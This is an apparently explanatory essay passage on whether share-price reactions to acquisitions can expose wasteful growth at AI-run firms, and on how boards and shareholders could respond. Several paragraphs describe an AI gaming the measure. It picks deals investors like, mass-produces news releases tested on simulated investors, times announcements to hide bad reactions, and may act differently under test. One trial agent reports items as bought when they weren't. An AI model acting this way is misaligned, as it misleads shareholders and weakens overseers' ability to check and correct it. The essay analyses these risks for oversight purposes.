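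Human managers have limited time for small acquisitions, while an AI might examine hundreds at once. Current agents may not be ready for this. Petersson said Andon Labs' agent handled single tasks very well but became overwhelmed when it received many requests at once. In a trial with about 25 journalists, it recorded some items as bought when they weren't.

Investors must also know enough to judge the deal, and they must judge it independently of the AI. This may become less likely as more investors rely on AI. Suppose an AI manager pays $125 million in cash for a target that it values at $130 million but is worth $100 million. Investors who use the same AI model may make the same mistake. The table assumes that the share price reflects the average valuation, weighted by how much money each group of investors manages, and that investors who don't use the model value the target correctly.

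| Share of money that relies on the same model | Investors' average valuation | Change in the acquirer's market value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $100 million | −$25 million |
| 50% | $115 million | −$10 million |
| 100% | $130 million | +$5 million |

The acquirer has overpaid by $25 million in every row. Real markets may correct some of this, because investors who notice the mistake can profit by betting against the acquirer. But they would be less likely to notice it if the AI also wrote the documents describing the deal. Valeant's investors welcomed its acquisitions before they knew how it sold its drugs, and an AI-run firm could be even harder for outsiders to understand.

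Share-price reactions to acquisitions can expose empire-building only if the firm grows by buying other firms. But an AI-run firm may not need to buy another firm's staff and expertise, because it can add copies of its AI as fast as it can pay for computing power. In the CEO Arena simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved high sales by spending more on marketing and capacity.

Event studies can measure the share-price reaction to a large internal project, such as the tyre plant Goodyear announced in 1988. But a firm that expands a little every week makes no single announcement to study. Its waste would appear gradually in its accounts and share price, mixed with everything else that affects them.

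Even if all these conditions hold, investors may welcome growth that harms other people. Suppose a firm buys its main competitor and raises prices, which increases its own value by $300 million but costs customers $500 million. The acquirer's share price rises, so an AI that made such deals would look like an excellent manager, even though the deals left people worse off overall.

The CEO Arena results show that such a conflict can arise without acquisitions. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol made its own firm richer but cost its rivals more than it gained. That isn't necessarily bad for society, because customers may benefit when firms compete harder, and the simulation did not measure their gains. But Sol's own profit did not reveal the effect on others, and a share price based on that profit wouldn't either.

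### What a fall might reveal about the AI

Announcement returns partly reflect news about the acquirer itself, which makes them a weaker measure of whether one purchase was worthwhile. That may be an advantage here, because someone worried about an AI-run firm mainly wants to know how the AI will behave in future.

The same model may run several firms, which would give researchers a larger sample. If it ran fifteen firms that each made five acquisitions a year, researchers would have, within a year, the 75 deals they need to detect an average loss of 1%. Pooling the deals would work only if the firms gave the model similar goals and announced their deals at different times. Developers often replace their models, and each new version might behave differently.

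Researchers could also check the share prices of other firms run by the same model that hadn't announced anything. Suppose one model runs a retailer and an unrelated shipping company. If the shipping company's shares fall when the retailer announces an acquisition, investors may have learned something worrying about the model, because the price the retailer is paying can't explain the fall. The same pattern across many firms would be much better evidence about the AI than the retailer's own announcement return.

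It still wouldn't show what was wrong with the AI. Investors might have decided that the model values growth too highly, that it is bad at valuing targets, or that someone has found a way to trick it. They might also have learned that the retailer's main business was declining, which would explain a fall in its own shares but not in the shipping company's. Any of these concerns about the model could justify an investigation, but each would need a different remedy.

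Investors can draw conclusions about the AI only if they know how much it decides. If a firm doesn't disclose this, investors may blame the AI for choices its human executives made, or the reverse.

### If the AI tries to improve the signal

A measure tends to become less reliable when people reward managers for improving it. If owners trained an AI to achieve high announcement returns, it might learn to choose deals that investors like instead of deals that create value. In Ben-David and colleagues' study, the type of deal that investors liked best also led to the most write-downs.

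An AI could also influence the news around a deal, as human managers already do. Ahern and Sosyura (2014), in *Who Writes the News?*, found that acquirers that paid with shares generated many more news stories between the start of merger talks and the public announcement. The coverage briefly raised their share prices while the firms were agreeing on how many shares the target's owners would receive. An AI could write far more news releases than a human press office and test different versions on simulated investors.

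Timing can also hide a bad reaction. A firm can publish good quarterly results on the day it announces an acquisition, as Valeant did with Salix, and this can distort the reaction whether or not the firm means it to. It can also hint at its plans for months, so that most of the fall in its share price happens before the three-day window opens. An AI might learn these methods without anyone intending it to if its training rewarded whatever produced the best returns.

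Owners could reduce the problem by monitoring announcement returns without using them to train or reward the AI. This separation would be hard to maintain because shareholders usually want managers to care about the share price, and an AI that reads financial news can learn which measures people are watching.

### Who could act on a warning?

A firm's board could respond by taking the choice of acquisitions away from the AI. If the board automated this by cancelling any deal after an announcement return below −5%, and three-day returns had a standard deviation of 3.5%, the rule would stop about 13% of deals that lowered the firm's value by 1% and about 8% of deals that had no effect on it. The rule would let most bad deals through and give the AI a reason to influence the news around its announcements.

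It would make more sense to treat a bad share-price reaction as a reason to investigate than as proof, especially since false alarms are common. Investigators could look at the AI's instructions and the records of its decisions. They could also give the AI the same proposed acquisition many times, with and without a growth target, and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can run this experiment on a human chief executive. The AI might behave differently in a test than in a real deal, but the comparison would still be better evidence of its goals than a three-day share-price movement.

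A board may hesitate to act even if the investigation finds a problem. If rivals also rely on AI, returning decisions to people could make the firm slower and less competitive, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Switching to another model might be easier, unless the firm has built all its systems around the current one.

If the board does nothing, shareholders need enough votes to replace it. Anthropic's share structure, for example, would make this very difficult, although people run the company. Fortune reported in October 2026 that public shareholders would have almost no control under the company's filing to go public. A trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders who disliked an acquisition could sell their shares, but they couldn't replace the board or accept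 a hostile bid that would give the buyer control.

Such a structure could help or hinder a response to an AI-run firm. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's shares, so they have less to lose personally when the price falls and may feel less pressure to act. But trustees without shares may be more willing to stop growth that harms people outside the firm, because they gain less from it.

At a firm with ordinary voting rights, a hostile buyer or an activist fund could step in after a series of bad acquisitions, but would do so only if it expected to profit. If an AI-run firm made money for its shareholders at other people's expense, neither would have a financial reason to intervene. Customers, workers and competitors would have to rely on regulators and courts, which would need evidence of higher prices or other harm, and the firm's share price doesn't provide that evidence.
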